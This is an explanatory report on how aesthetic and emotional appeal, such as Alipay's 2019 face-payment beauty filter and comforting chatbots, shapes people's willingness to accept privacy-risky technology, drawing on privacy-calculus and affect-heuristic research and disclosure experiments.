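# Vanity and comfort as drivers of adoption for risky AI features

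## What does it mean to adopt a risky AI feature for looks or comfort?

In July 2019 the Chinese mobile payment service Alipay announced that its "Smile to Pay" shop terminals, which take payment by scanning a customer's face, would start showing customers a beautified picture of themselves. The system would still match the unretouched image, Quartz reported, so the filter did not make payment faster or more accurate. According to TechNode, Alipay hoped the filter would win over women who disliked how they looked on the screen.

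Theories of why people adopt technology long gave little room to vanity and comfort. The standard technology acceptance model explains adoption by two beliefs, that a system is useful and that it is easy to use. Researchers later added many other factors, including enjoyment (Hornbæk and Hertzum, 2017). Separate research on privacy deals with harm. Its central theory, the privacy calculus, holds that people disclose data when they expect the benefits to exceed the risks. This report draws on both areas to examine why people accept a risky feature partly because it flatters, amuses or consoles them. A feature is risky here if it adds surveillance, collects sensitive data or gives an AI system new powers over the user's affairs.

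### Payoffs and risks

A feature's functional benefit is the practical help it gives the user, such as speed, accuracy, or saved money or effort. Paying by face, for example, saves a shopper from taking out her phone. An aesthetic benefit is the pleasure of looking good or of having an attractive image or object, such as a selfie with smoother skin. An emotional benefit is the comfort, company, reassurance or amusement a feature gives, as when a chatbot replies patiently to a worried message late at night.

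Real features can mix comfort with practical help. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 American chatbot users about what empathy from a chatbot meant to them. The participants counted helpfulness as part of it, along with understanding, and most did not believe that the chatbot cared about them as a person would. They still told it more than they otherwise would have, because it understood their situation and was useful. People may therefore be drawn to a seemingly comforting conversation in good part because it is useful.

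The risks include surveillance, data collection and capability expansion. Surveillance means that someone gains a way to watch or identify people. Paying for groceries by face is an everyday example, because the system relies on a face template, a string of numbers computed from a face that lets it recognise the same person again. Data collection happens when, for example, a user describes an illness to a chatbot. Much of the danger there lies in secondary use, the use of data for a purpose other than the one the user gave it for. Capability expansion means that a system gains new powers, such as lasting memory, the ability to contact the user first, or access to accounts. A person who lets an assistant order and pay for a bubble tea has accepted some capability expansion, because even this trivial purchase involves authorising software to spend money. Alipay's AI payment product passed 100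 million users in February 2026, according to WiT's *Ant Group's Alipay AI Pay and AI Health App AQ surpass 100M* (2026), and people used it for drinks and cinema tickets.

### Reward, barrier and misjudgement

Looks or comfort can raise adoption through a reward effect, in which they add a benefit that outweighs a risk the user judges correctly. For example, someone may know that a portrait app will keep her photographs but use it because she wants the portrait more than she minds the app keeping them.

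In a barrier effect, a feature's looks or comfort remove an embarrassment or discomfort that had kept people away. Face payment has such a barrier, because having an audience puts some customers off. Gao, Rong and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Convenience or Saving Face*, analysed transactions from three retail chains and found that customers were less likely to pay by face when more people stood in line behind them. The marginal effect was a 4.75% fall in the probability of using it, and the potential effect reached 48.42%.

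In the misjudgement effect, by contrast, the pleasing part of a feature makes the user underestimate its risk. A user may relax because a design is cheerful, even though the design is no evidence of who will store the data or for how long.

A simple rule makes the differences easier to see. It is an illustration made for this text, not a published model, and its units are arbitrary. A person adopts a feature if

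F + A − S − R′ > 0

where F is the functional payoff, A the aesthetic or emotional payoff, S the embarrassment or discomfort of using the feature, and R′ the risk as the person perceives it. The true risk, R, is absent because people act on what they believe.

If a feature has F = 2, A = 3, S = 0 and a true risk of 6, a well-informed user, whose perceived risk R′ equals the true risk R, gets 2 + 3 − 0 − 6 = −1 and declines. If the pleasant design lowers the perceived risk to 4.2, the sum becomes 2 + 3 − 0 − 4.2 = +0.8 and the user adopts, although the sum at the true risk is still −1. A small error in judging the odds can cause this. If a harm of size 60 has a 10% chance of happening, the true risk is 6, but a user who puts the chance at 7% gets 4.2.

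For a barrier case, let F = 4, A = 0 and R′ = R = 2, and let S = 3 because people in the queue can see the customer's face on the screen. The sum is 4 + 0 − 3 − 2 = −1. If the shop turns the screen away from the queue, S drops to 1 and the sum rises to +1. The customer, who judged the risk correctly throughout, now uses a feature that was already worth using.

A reward case changes only A. With F = 2, S = 0 and R′ = R = 4, a plain version of the feature scores −2. Adding a pleasure worth 3 raises the score to +1.

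In this model, removing embarrassment as a barrier can win over only people for whom F + A already exceeds R′, because S cannot fall below zero. Increasing pleasure has no such limit, since a large enough A outweighs any risk.

### Why the difference matters

A company that counts only new users cannot tell whether they adopted a feature for its reward or because they misjudged it, and the two should be judged differently. Someone who adopts for the reward may be making a sound choice. People pay for haircuts and jewellery, and it would be odd to treat the pleasure of a good picture as a lesser reason than saving ten seconds at a till. Misjudgement undermines consent, because the user has agreed to something other than what was offered.

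Ignorance alone is a poor test of whether consent is valid, because if people had to estimate such risks accurately, arguably no consent to data collection would count. But an error caused by the product's own design differs from ordinary ignorance, because the company controls the cause and gains from the result.

Barrier effects are usually benign, but they can cause harm when the user underrates the risk. Suppose that F = 3, A = 0 and S = 2, and that the user rates the risk at 2 when it is really 5. With the embarrassment, she values the feature at −1 and doesn't adopt it. Without it, she values the feature at +1 and adopts it, although its true value to her is −2, so the embarrassment had been protecting her. Chatbots may produce a similar effect. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) found that participants often worried about peers gossiping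 about them or judging them, rather than about how an AI system collects, stores and draws inferences from what they tell it. Confiding in a chatbot instead of a friend removes the social risk they worry about, but still exposes them to the risks of data collection.

The rule has a forerunner that is fuller and harder to use. Acquisti (2004), in *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification*, wrote down the problem that a perfectly rational person would solve when choosing a technology d for some transaction:

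U = δ(v(a), p(a)) + γ(v(t), p(t)) − c

The term v(a) is the expected payoff from keeping certain information private, and p(a) is the probability of keeping it private with technology d. Likewise, v(t) is the expected payoff from completing the transaction, and p(t) is the probability of completing it with technology d. The cost of using the technology is c, and the functions δ and γ express how much weight the person gives to privacy and to the transaction. The person picks the d that makes U largest, which may mean no transaction at all. The simple rule is a shorter version of this, in which the value of the transaction is split into F and A, R′ combines the loss of privacy with its probability, and S is part of the cost.

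Acquisti argued that no human being could apply the equation. People lack the information, such as the chance that data they release today will lead to identity theft in five years, and could not process all of it if they had it. Even if they could, they might act against their own judgement, because they give too much weight to the present and too little to the future. This bias can lead people to adopt a feature even when they judge its risk correctly. Suppose the user in the first worked example knows that the risk is 6, but gives a harm that lies years away only seven-tenths of its weight. She counts the risk as 4.2 and adopts at +0.8, the same score as the user misled by the pleasant design. Accurate information would have stopped the misled user but not her. Acquisti offered this bias as an explanation of the privacy paradox, the gap between the concern people state about privacy and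 what they do.

The rule also simplifies by treating A and R′ as separate quantities, though they may be linked. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) had 1,552 people rate three technologies, including nuclear power, before and after reading a short description. They confirmed an older finding that a description of high benefits makes people judge the risks lower. If pleasing features work in the same way, the reward they offer may lead people to underestimate their risks.

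### What counts as evidence

Adoption shows only that the sum was above zero. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people value from what they choose, but with four quantities in the sum, a choice reveals little about any one of them. What evidence can establish depends on how well it separates one quantity from the others.

The weakest kind of evidence that people adopted a feature for looks or comfort is that it is popular and happens to be pleasing. A hundred million users may have come for convenience, out of curiosity or because their friends did. Imitation alone can have a strong effect. In Gao and colleagues' data, the influence of earlier customers who paid by face could raise the probability that the next customer did so by 20.90%.

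Users' stated reasons are somewhat better evidence, since they at least show that some motives are present. Alipay's filter rested on an online poll in which over 60% of more than 40,000 respondents said that paying by face made them feel ugly. Such answers establish that people have the feeling, but not whether they would behave differently without it. Interviews have the same weakness even when researchers conduct them carefully. Cao and colleagues kept the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid prompting anyone, but they interviewed only people who had already felt empathy from a chatbot, so they had no comparison group. Stated reasons are close to useless for detecting the misjudgement effect, because a user who could report that a charming design had lowered her guard would already have seen through it.

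*The Effect of Social Interaction on Economic Transactions* (Goldfarb, McDevitt and colleagues, 2014) examines how orders changed after a pizza delivery restaurant added online ordering to its phone and counter service. The average item in an online order had 3% more calories and 14% more special instructions than one in a phone order, which fits the idea that people hold back when a clerk is listening. The records followed the same customers before and after the change, so a difference in clientele does not easily explain the result. But customers chose when to use the website, and someone in the mood for a large, complicated pizza might have gone there for that reason. People whose earlier orders had been complicated or full of errors were no more likely than others to move online, which partly answers this doubt.

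A randomised experiment removes the choice, and the same researchers used one that Systembolaget, Sweden's state alcohol monopoly, ran in the 1990s. Systembolaget picked fourteen fairly isolated towns with one shop each, matched them in seven pairs by population, economy and alcohol sales, and converted one randomly chosen shop in each pair from counter service to self-service. Prices and the product range stayed the same, and there were no competitors to react. In the converted shops, where customers no longer had to say a product's name to a clerk, the market share of products with hard-to-pronounce names rose by 8.4%. Software companies use the same method in A/B tests, showing two versions of a product to random groups of users and comparing what the groups do.

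Randomisation establishes that the design caused the change, but the reason may still be unclear. In the Swedish shops, Goldfarb and colleagues could not rule out that customers had feared getting the wrong bottle more than looking foolish. The pizza data were weaker in other respects but helped here, because online customers also asked more often for double toppings, which are easy to order by phone.

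To test whether a feature's appearance makes people misjudge its risk, a study must measure more than use. It must change how the feature looks without changing how it handles data, then record how risky people think it is or how much they disclose. *Strangers on a Plane* (John, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2011) came close to this by using jokey and official-looking versions of one survey. This method doesn't require knowing the true risk. If appearance doesn't affect what happens to the data and the two groups still perceive different levels of risk, at least one group is wrong.

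## Does feeling good make people underrate privacy risks?

Two theories lead to different predictions about what happens when a designer makes a feature more attractive without changing how it handles data. Researchers who study the privacy calculus, in which people weigh expected benefits against expected risks, have usually treated the two estimates as independent. If they are, a prettier screen could raise the benefits people expect but should not change their estimate of the risk.

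The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how risky or useful something is by their affect, a quick, automatic sense that it is good or bad. People who like a thing tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and people who dislike it do the opposite. If people judge apps this way, a prettier screen should make an app seem less risky.

People are also less sensitive to amounts when they judge by feeling. *Blissfully Ignorant* (Kehr, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which Hsee and Rottenstreich asked people to donate money to save either one panda or four. They offered about the same for one panda as for four when cute pictures represented the animals, but more for four when plain black dots did. By analogy, someone charmed by an app might feel equally relaxed whether it collects the age of her car or records where she goes.

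### An attractive driving app

Kehr and colleagues tested this idea on a smartphone app that an insurance company was developing. The app would record how people drove, give them feedback to make them safer drivers, and send all the data to the insurer. In a preliminary study, 102 people rated possible screenshots and types of data. The researchers then picked one screenshot that people liked and one that left them indifferent, along with three types of data that people considered sensitive (location, speeding and time of trip) and three that they considered less sensitive (car type, year of construction and distance travelled).

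The two screenshots and two sets of data made four versions of a product page, and each participant saw one at random. The analysis covered 186 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 228 German-speaking Swiss.

The table adds up the coefficients that Kehr and colleagues report to show how risky each group thought it would be to give the app their data. The values are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread. In each country, zero is the group with the neutral screenshot and the less sensitive data.

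| Screenshot | Data the app collects | Perceived risk, US | Perceived risk, Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Less sensitive | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral | Sensitive | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Appealing | Less sensitive | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Appealing | Sensitive | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The American results fit the affect heuristic. People who saw the neutral screenshot thought the app riskier when it collected sensitive data, but people who saw the appealing one thought it nearly as risky whichever set of data it collected. For sensitive data, the appealing screenshot lowered perceived risk by 0.17 standard deviations, a small effect. The average person who saw the appealing screenshot rated the risk lower than about 57% of those who saw the neutral one, where 50% would mean no difference.

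The Swiss results fit less well. The appealing screenshot again removed the distinction between sensitive and less sensitive data, but by raising the perceived risk of the less sensitive data, and it made no difference for sensitive data. Kehr and colleagues conclude that people in both countries underestimated risks when they saw the appealing design, but the Swiss results support only the weaker claim that people paid less attention to what the app collected, much as the donors ignored the number of pandas. The appealing screenshot did not change how much benefit people expected in either country, although the affect heuristic implies that it should.

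The experiment also measured only intentions. Participants rated how likely they were to give the app their information, but never gave it any. The researchers' statistical model links perceived risk to a feeling of privacy, and that feeling to the intention to disclose. With its American coefficients, the model predicts that the fall of 0.17 in perceived risk would raise the intention by 0.17 × 0.56 × 0.70, or about 0.07 standard deviations. An effect that small is hard to detect in a sample of 186. A Swiss insurance company paid for part of the research. Kehr and colleagues describe their work on feelings as preliminary.

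### A playful website

To measure what people revealed, John and colleagues asked 200 students at Carnegie Mellon University the same fifteen intrusive questions on one of three versions of a website. One version had the title "How BAD Are U???" in red letters, with a cartoon devil. Another had a formal title and the university's crest, and the third was plain. Students answered yes to 28% of the questions on the playful version, 21% on the plain one and 17% on the official one. On the playful site, 45% admitted they had tried to peek at someone else's email, compared with 29% on the official site.

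Students who used the playful site also reported less worry about privacy, averaging 1.8 on a five-point scale against 2.3 on the other versions. But when the researchers showed the playful and official sites to 30 other students and asked how secure each seemed, the playful one scored 7.5 and the official one 20.9. The playful design therefore seems to have made people worry less about privacy while using the site, even though it looked less secure to people who were only asked to judge its security.

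A simpler explanation was that the devil and the red letters made bad behaviour look cool, so people were happier to admit to it or even boast. John and colleagues tested this with another 180 students, who also rated how cool each behaviour was and how intrusive they found each question. The playful version again drew more admissions on intrusive questions (33% against 26%) and made no difference on harmless ones. It did not make the behaviours seem cooler, but it made the questions seem slightly less intrusive, averaging 2.1 on a four-point scale against 2.2.

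These experiments come closer to showing a misjudgement effect than the one on the driving app, because they recorded disclosure and the students answered the same researchers' questions whichever design they saw. However, the researchers could not check whether the admissions were true. In one experiment they asked participants whether they had been tempted to admit to things they had not done, and found no difference between the designs, but this too relies on honest answers. The gap between the playful and official versions also shrank, from 11 percentage points in the first test of the design to 7 in the second and 4 in the third and largest test.

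It is also unclear whether pleasure was responsible. John and colleagues built the playful site to look unprofessional and did not measure whether people enjoyed it more. Another of their experiments shows that presentation can change disclosure without adding any pleasure. They asked 890 visitors to the *New York Times* website about sixteen behaviours in a survey called "Test Your Ethics". Half answered yes or no to whether they had done each one. The others rated how unethical each behaviour was, using one scale if they had done it and another if they had not, so their choice of scale revealed whether they had done it.

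On the nine intrusive questions, people made admissions 24% of the time when asked indirectly and 19% when asked directly. Indirect questioning raised the share who admitted to cheating on their taxes from 12.9% to 21.7%, and the share who admitted to a false insurance claim from 2.6% to 6.2%. It made no significant difference on the seven tamer questions, such as one about littering. Rating the ethics of tax evasion is no more fun than answering yes or no, so enjoyment probably doesn't explain the effect. The indirect questions and the cartoon devil may both have worked by keeping people from thinking about privacy.

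### Keeping privacy out of mind

John and colleagues tested this explanation in a final experiment with 769 people. Before the intrusive survey, some participants identified phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or card details. Others identified endangered fish in photographs. After the fish task, the playful site drew more admissions than the official one, 33% against 29%. After the phishing task, the two sites drew similar numbers. This suggests that a playful design increases admissions mainly among people who are not thinking about privacy. If its appeal were strong enough to outweigh a risk people had in mind, the playful site should still have drawn more admissions after the phishing task.

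In *Now that you mention it* (2017), Marreiros, Tonin and colleagues found that even good news about privacy can make people more guarded. They gave 475 people one of three newspaper extracts. One described how Facebook made money from its users' data, another how Dropbox and Microsoft had adopted a standard to protect customers' data, and the third was about the health benefits of wearable devices. The participants then filled in a form about themselves, on which first name and email address were optional.

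People who had read either article about privacy were less likely to give their name or email address than those who had read about wearable devices. Whether the privacy news was good or bad made no significant difference. One analysis left out people who had taken the wearables article as good news about how a company treats its users. In that analysis, the reassuring privacy article lowered the share who gave a name by about 14 percentage points and the share who gave an email address by about 13. Yet none of the articles changed how concerned people said they were about privacy.

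In the phishing experiment, any extra disclosure by people who had not just thought about privacy may not have been a mistake, because reminders can make people too careful as well as suitably careful. Readers of the reassuring article became more cautious even though they had learned that some companies were protecting data well. John and colleagues make a similar point about their playful site, which would have helped users who were too guarded and harmed those who were already too open.

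### Choosing not to look

Some people may suspect that a feature puts their privacy at risk and prefer not to find out. In *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?* (2018), the economist Dan Svirsky tested this with a real transaction. Svirsky recruited 621 people on Mechanical Turk to answer a short survey about their health and finances. Before they began, they chose between two bonuses, one for answering anonymously ("high privacy") and one for logging in with Facebook ("low privacy"), which gave Svirsky their name, profile picture, gender and email address.

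One group could see the terms of both options, and 67% of them refused to share their Facebook profile for an extra 50 cents. Another group could see the size of each bonus, but not the privacy setting that came with it. They knew that one of the two options would take away their anonymity, and that they could click a button to find out which. The click was free and instant, and it revealed only the words "high privacy" or "low privacy". In this group, 56% did not click, and only 40% kept their profile private.

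Ignorance does not explain this well, because people could see the information with one click. Indifference does not explain it either, because most of the first group refused the money and both groups were random samples of the same people. If the groups were alike, at least 23% of people would both refuse the open offer and decline to look, since the two shares, 67% and 56%, add up to 123%.

Not looking could also be expensive. Svirsky gave a third group a list of prices, and 42% of them would not share their profile even for $5, roughly an hour's earnings on the site. If someone like this takes the extra 50 cents without looking, she has an even chance of losing privacy worth more than $5 to her. On average, this leaves her more than $2.25 worse off than looking first, which was free.

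By chance, Svirsky had run an earlier version of the experiment a few weeks before newspapers reported, in March 2018, that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of Facebook accounts. He repeated it with new participants at the height of the scandal and again about forty days later. Among people who could see the terms, about two thirds kept their profile private in all three rounds. Among those whose terms were hidden, the share rose from 40% before the scandal to 58% at its height, then fell to 46%. The scandal seems to have made people more willing to look at the terms without changing how much they valued privacy, though Svirsky notes that other changes in the participant pool could have played a part.

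A pleasing feature might encourage this kind of avoidance because people do not want a warning to spoil it. Svirsky's experiment cannot confirm this, because he varied only whether people could see the terms, and the reward was money. It does show that people can end up with less privacy than they would choose with the terms in view, even if they never formed a mistaken belief about the risk.

### Good moods, games and to-do lists

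If good feelings in general made people less careful about privacy, a cheerful film should do so as much as a cheerful app. Nwadike and Groß (2019), in *Investigation of the Effect of Incidental Fear Privacy Behavioral Intention*, showed about 330 people three film scenes: a neutral one from a nature documentary, a happy one from *When Harry Met Sally* and a frightening one from *The Shining*. After each scene, participants answered questions about how willing they were to disclose information, protect it and complete transactions online. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

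Both the happy and the frightening scene slightly raised people's overall intention to protect their privacy compared with the neutral one, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effects of the two emotions hardly differed, and neither emotion significantly changed people's willingness to disclose information. Nwadike and Groß suggest that any strong emotion may make people more protective. But the neutral scene always came first, so people's answers may have shifted because they were filling in the same questionnaire again.

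The films were also a weak test. Average happiness ratings were 2.54 after the comedy and 2.24 after the horror film, and a few people reported enjoying *The Shining*. More importantly, the mood came from something unrelated to the decision. Psychologists call this incidental affect, and distinguish it from integral affect, which comes from the thing being judged. The appealing screenshot of the driving app was meant to produce integral affect, as are beauty filters and charming chatbots. The film experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that companies could get more data just by putting people in a good mood, but it provides little evidence on whether people underrate the risks of a product they find attractive.

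In *Putting the privacy paradox to the test*, Barth, de Jong and colleagues (2019) compared apps for fun with practical ones and recorded what people actually installed. They gave master's students at a Dutch university, nearly all computer scientists, ten euros each to choose an app, install it on their own phone and use it for a week. Some chose from five to-do list apps, others from five tower defence games. In each set, one app cost money and asked for no permissions, while the free ones asked for progressively more access to the phone. The students could keep any money they did not spend.

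Only 39 students completed every stage on an Android phone. Of these, 77% chose one of the two most intrusive apps, and two students bought the private one. The hypothesis was that people looking for entertainment would be less careful, but 70% of the students choosing a game took one of the two most intrusive apps, against 82% of those choosing a to-do list. That difference was not statistically significant. Both students who bought the private app were choosing a game. With 17 students in one group and 22 in the other, the study could have missed even a fairly large effect. The students also knew they could delete the app after a week.

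People give pleasure a modest place when they describe what draws them to apps. Bemmann and Mayer (2024), in *The Impact of Data Privacy on Users' Smartphone App Adoption Decisions*, asked 100 people to rate, on a scale up to 100, how likely they would be to install an app that offered each of ten benefits. The median answer was 79.5 for a more productive daily life, 77 for amusement and 68.5 for a sense of comfort. The differences were small, and people may give more weight to respectable reasons when they answer in general terms. Barth and colleagues saw something similar with their students, who ranked design fourteenth out of seventeen considerations before choosing an app but third immediately afterward, behind price and other users' ratings.

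### Is the privacy paradox real?

The Dutch students' behavior fit the privacy paradox. Half of them fell into the most concerned of the three categories in a standard index of privacy attitudes, and they averaged 5.5 out of 7 on a scale of worry about surveillance by apps. They understood the technology and had money to pay for privacy, so neither ignorance nor lack of money explains their choices. Svirsky describes a similar mismatch in an experiment by Athey and colleagues, who gave students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology some Bitcoin and a choice of four digital wallets. The order of the wallets affected the students' choices, but their stated concern for privacy did not predict them.

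The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that people can say they care about privacy and still share their data without any paradox. Their stated concern is about the value of privacy in general, across many situations, but when they hand data to a particular app, they are judging one risk in one setting. A person can value privacy highly and still think that a to-do list is unlikely to harm her, just as someone who values her health may eat a slice of cake. On this view, people's behavior in one case does not show how much they value privacy overall.

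Kehr and colleagues' results give this argument some support. People's general concern about privacy and general trust in apps explained only 19% of the variation in Americans' willingness to share data with the driving app, and 15% among the Swiss. Adding people's judgments of this particular app's risks and benefits raised those figures to 58% and 50%. Part of the increase arises because people rated the app's risks and their willingness to share in the same short questionnaire, and answers to such similar questions tend to agree.

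Solove's objection weakens any argument that infers from the gap between concern and behaviour that people must have been fooled, whether by pleasure or by something else. It applies less to the experiments. In Svirsky's study, both groups decided about the same Facebook profile, the same researcher and the same 50 cents, so the difference between them cannot come from comparing a general value with a specific choice.

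Resignation is another possible explanation. People may believe that companies will get their data whatever they do, and stop trying to prevent it. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose work Barth and colleagues cite, call a related attitude privacy cynicism. A resigned user may think data collection is very dangerous but see almost no extra danger in one more app. Resigned users and users who misjudge the risk may both install a feature, but if asked about it, resigned users should call it dangerous and the others should call it fairly safe.

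The evidence is mixed on whether resignation explains these choices. The Dutch students fit the explanation, because they worried a great deal and still chose intrusive apps, though they may equally have wanted to keep the ten euros. The students on John and colleagues' playful site do not fit it, because they reported less concern than the others. Resignation also does not explain why two thirds of Svirsky's participants turned down 50 cents when they could see the terms. People who believed their Facebook data was already lost would have had little reason to refuse the money.

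Resigned users may nevertheless be the easiest to win over with a pleasing feature. Someone who thinks one more app does no further harm can be persuaded to install it by even a small pleasure, because that pleasure does not have to outweigh or disguise a risk.

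## Did beauty filters persuade people to pay with their faces?

When Alipay added a beauty filter to its payment terminals in July 2019, it made a feature more pleasing without changing how it handled data, much as Kehr and colleagues did with their screenshots of a driving app. The researchers compared people who saw the more pleasing version with people who did not, but Alipay published no such comparison. No public figures show how many customers paid by face before and after the filter, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it persuaded anyone. Researchers have measured a closely related effect, whether customers avoid paying by face when other people may be watching.

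### How a face payment works

Customers have to enrol before they can pay with their faces. An Alipay user opens the app, switches on face payment, takes a selfie and enters digits from her phone number or a one-time passcode, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition payments uptake in China modest, launched in Moscow Metro*. Alipay computes a face template from the selfie and links it to her account.

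Customers paying at Alipay's upgraded Dragonfly terminal looked into a structured light camera, according to Biometric Update's *Alipay upgrades facial recognition payment tech with demand spike expected*. Such a camera projects a pattern onto the face and works out the face's shape from how the pattern bends. This makes it hard to pay with someone else's photograph, although the technology company Kneron says it fooled both Alipay's and WeChat's systems with 3D masks.

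The system then compares the new scan with information stored in the cloud (Xinmin Weekly, 2019). Two scans of the same face never produce identical numbers, so the system charges the customer's account if her scan is similar enough to her template. A similar face does not prove that its owner wants to pay. A Chinese central bank official made this point in Yicai Global's *PBOC Stresses Safeguards When Facial Recognition Tech Is Used in Payments*, arguing that cameras can capture people's faces without their knowledge and that payment systems should check more than the face.

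Alipay's filter changed the picture on the screen but not the one used for matching. The company said that the software "thinned" and "lightened" the customer's face, and that the retouched image disappeared when she walked away (Song, *Alipay thinks making you look prettier will boost face-scanning adoption*).

### Why Alipay added the filter

Alipay had already invested heavily in face payment. It released its first Dragonfly terminal in December 2018, and its rival WeChat released a terminal called Frog three months later. In April 2019 Alipay promised to spend 3 billion yuan (about $448 million) promoting its system across China (Liao 2019, *Alipay to Spend USD448 Million Plugging New Face Scanner*).

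On 2 July Alipay announced the filter on the social network Weibo, in response to a poll by the technology channel of the news portal Sina. NFCW's *Alipay to use 'beauty filter' to boost adoption of face payments terminals* reports that the poll asked people to be honest about whether they felt ugly when they paid by face. According to TechNode, at least 60% felt ugly, around 27% cared more about the payment than about their looks, and fewer than 10% thought they looked the same as in photographs.

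These shares are a poor guide to customers in general, because people chose whether to vote. If customers who felt ugly on screen were three times as likely to vote as everyone else, a result of 60% would mean that only a third of customers felt that way. A larger poll would not correct this error.

Alipay said in its press release that 80% of female respondents to a Sina survey gave the lack of a beautifying feature as a reason they were reluctant to pay by face. Sina's channel also pointed to data showing that men used Alipay's face payment more than women did. This difference fits Alipay's explanation, but it could have other causes. One Weibo user feared that the machine would not recognise a face wearing makeup. The filter could not address that concern because it did not change how the system matched faces.

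Alipay seems to have settled on the filter before the poll closed. Sixth Tone reported that the company made its announcement while voting was still going on. By then, Alipay had tried the filter in some of its own shops and, according to Quartz, had put similar ones in its phone app. It may have used the poll mainly for publicity. Still, the episode shows that Alipay thought looks were a barrier to paying by face.

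### What happened afterwards

The number of face-scanning terminals in shops is better evidence of subsidies than of customers' feelings. Alipay's online shop ran out of terminals on the day it announced the filter, according to the press release, but shops buy the terminals, and they had other reasons to want them. Xinmin Weekly found that Alipay and WeChat were paying agents a subsidy for every terminal they put into use. An agent in Anhui province named Tao paid 1,599 yuan for a Dragonfly 2 with an official price of 1,999 yuan, and gave terminals free or cheaply to shops with high takings.

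Payment figures don't make the filter's effect clear either. Alipay reported that sales through smart payment technologies rose by 90% during the National Day holiday that October, three months after the filter arrived. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition payment not a hit yet in China* notes that this category included other technologies besides face payment. The article also describes a state radio report that customers made little use of the face terminals because they worried about security.

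Analysts told the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2020 that face payment had largely failed to catch on (Reville, 2020, *Can Facial Pay Work in China?*). They blamed a cumbersome sign-up and concerns about how companies would use the images. The filter had been running for over a year by then. Use might have been even lower without it, and the pandemic had put many shoppers in masks. Alipay could have measured the filter's effect by switching it on in a randomly chosen half of its terminals, but it has published no such test.

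### Paying in front of a queue

Gao and colleagues found that customers paid by face less often when more people stood in line behind them. This is the strongest measured evidence, and it comes from self-checkout transactions, which record what customers did.

Suppose that 20% of customers would pay by face with nobody behind them, roughly the share that a supermarket cashier described to the *Wall Street Journal*. If the reported percentages are relative reductions, the marginal effect of 4.75% lowers that share to about 19%, and the full effect of up to 48.42% lowers it to about 10%. They cannot be reductions in percentage points at this starting level, because subtracting 48 points from 20% would give a negative share.

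The audience mattered less to experienced users. Each additional experience of paying by face weakened the effect by 7.79%, which would reduce the 4.75% to about 4.4%. If every further use weakened the remaining effect by the same proportion, it would halve after about nine uses, or two months for someone who paid by face once a week. If so, a beauty filter would help most in a customer's first few weeks, when Alipay most needed to win her over. However, the people who mind an audience least may also be the ones who keep paying by face, in which case practice explains less of the difference.

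Customers can also encourage each other to pay by face, through the imitation described earlier. A filter that won over only a few people could therefore have a larger effect, because those few would influence the customers behind them. Imitation could also amplify the effect of a discount or a helpful shop assistant, so a rise in use after the filter was introduced would not by itself show that the filter caused it.

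Based on their results, Gao and colleagues suggest that companies could reduce the discomfort by adding a privacy screen or beautifying the customer's image. They did not test either idea.

### Is it vanity?

Some customers may avoid paying by face in front of a queue because they dislike how they look on the screen. One Weibo user complained that the camera distorted her face while a line of people could see it, and another said that even her mother would not recognise her.

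Other people may have feared making a mistake in public. Gao and colleagues draw on research into stage fright, including a study of orchestral musicians, who presumably worry more about playing badly than about looking bad. A customer whose face the machine rejects twice has made a mistake in public, even if she looks good on the screen. This kind of embarrassment also occurs with machines that don't show the customer's face, such as the self-service kiosks that researchers at CUHK Business School in Hong Kong studied. The school mentions a poll in which 70% of respondents said they would avoid a kiosk if a staffed counter had a queue of similar length.

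A queue also puts people under time pressure. Someone with five people waiting behind her may choose her usual way of paying because she knows it will work, without considering her looks or dignity.

Companies could tell these motives apart by trying different remedies. A beauty filter should help only people who dislike their picture. Turning the screen away from the queue should also help people who are afraid of being seen fumbling. Faster recognition should help people in a hurry. Nobody has published a comparison of the three.

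"Vanity" may also be the wrong word. Most of the comments that reporters quoted came from people who didn't want strangers to see a bad picture of them, which is closer to embarrassment than to pride. In the terms used earlier, Alipay was aiming for a barrier effect, but it also offered a reward, since its announcement promised that customers would look even better than in a beauty camera. Comparing busy and empty shops could separate the two effects. The filter should make the most difference in long queues if it worked by removing embarrassment, but it should also attract people in an empty shop if they enjoyed the flattering picture for its own sake.

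### Convenience, trust and privacy

Most research on face payment covers its practical benefits and risks but not users' appearance. *Biometric payments*, published by the Swiss bank UBS in 2020, puts a card or QR code payment at about 15 seconds and a face payment at about one second. Customers may not save that much time in practice, because some at one supermarket needed extra time for the camera to capture their faces. The supermarket chain CP Lotus said at an Alipay event that with face payment one cashier could manage three tills, which made checkout 50% more efficient.

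Nan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Factors affecting intention of consumers in using face recognition*, surveyed 305 people in China. The strongest influence on their intention to pay by face was relative advantage, the belief that paying by face is better than other ways of paying. Lim, Cheah and colleagues, in *Pay with a smile?*, surveyed 667 visitors to the Beijing Winter Olympics who had already paid by face, and found that trust and a sense of better service made them want to continue. They did not include embarrassment in their model, so they could not have detected an effect of concern about looks. Their sample also excluded anyone who had never paid by face because the screen put them off.

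Interviews leave people freer to raise their own concerns. Mortimer, Keating and colleagues interviewed 21 potential users for *Paying with your face* and identified four barriers, none of which was about looks: not knowing the retailer, being happy with existing ways of paying, expecting too little help, and fear of overspending. One participant trusted the supermarket chain Woolworths with her data more than a small shop because she thought Woolworths would protect its image. Some participants worried about leaks, while others thought paying by face was safer than paying by card. But the participants were imagining a payment system, and might not have thought about how they would look on the screen until they saw themselves on it in a queue.

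Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Consumer attitudes toward facial recognition payment* that face payment can make shopping more enjoyable, a benefit that does not depend on a flattering picture.

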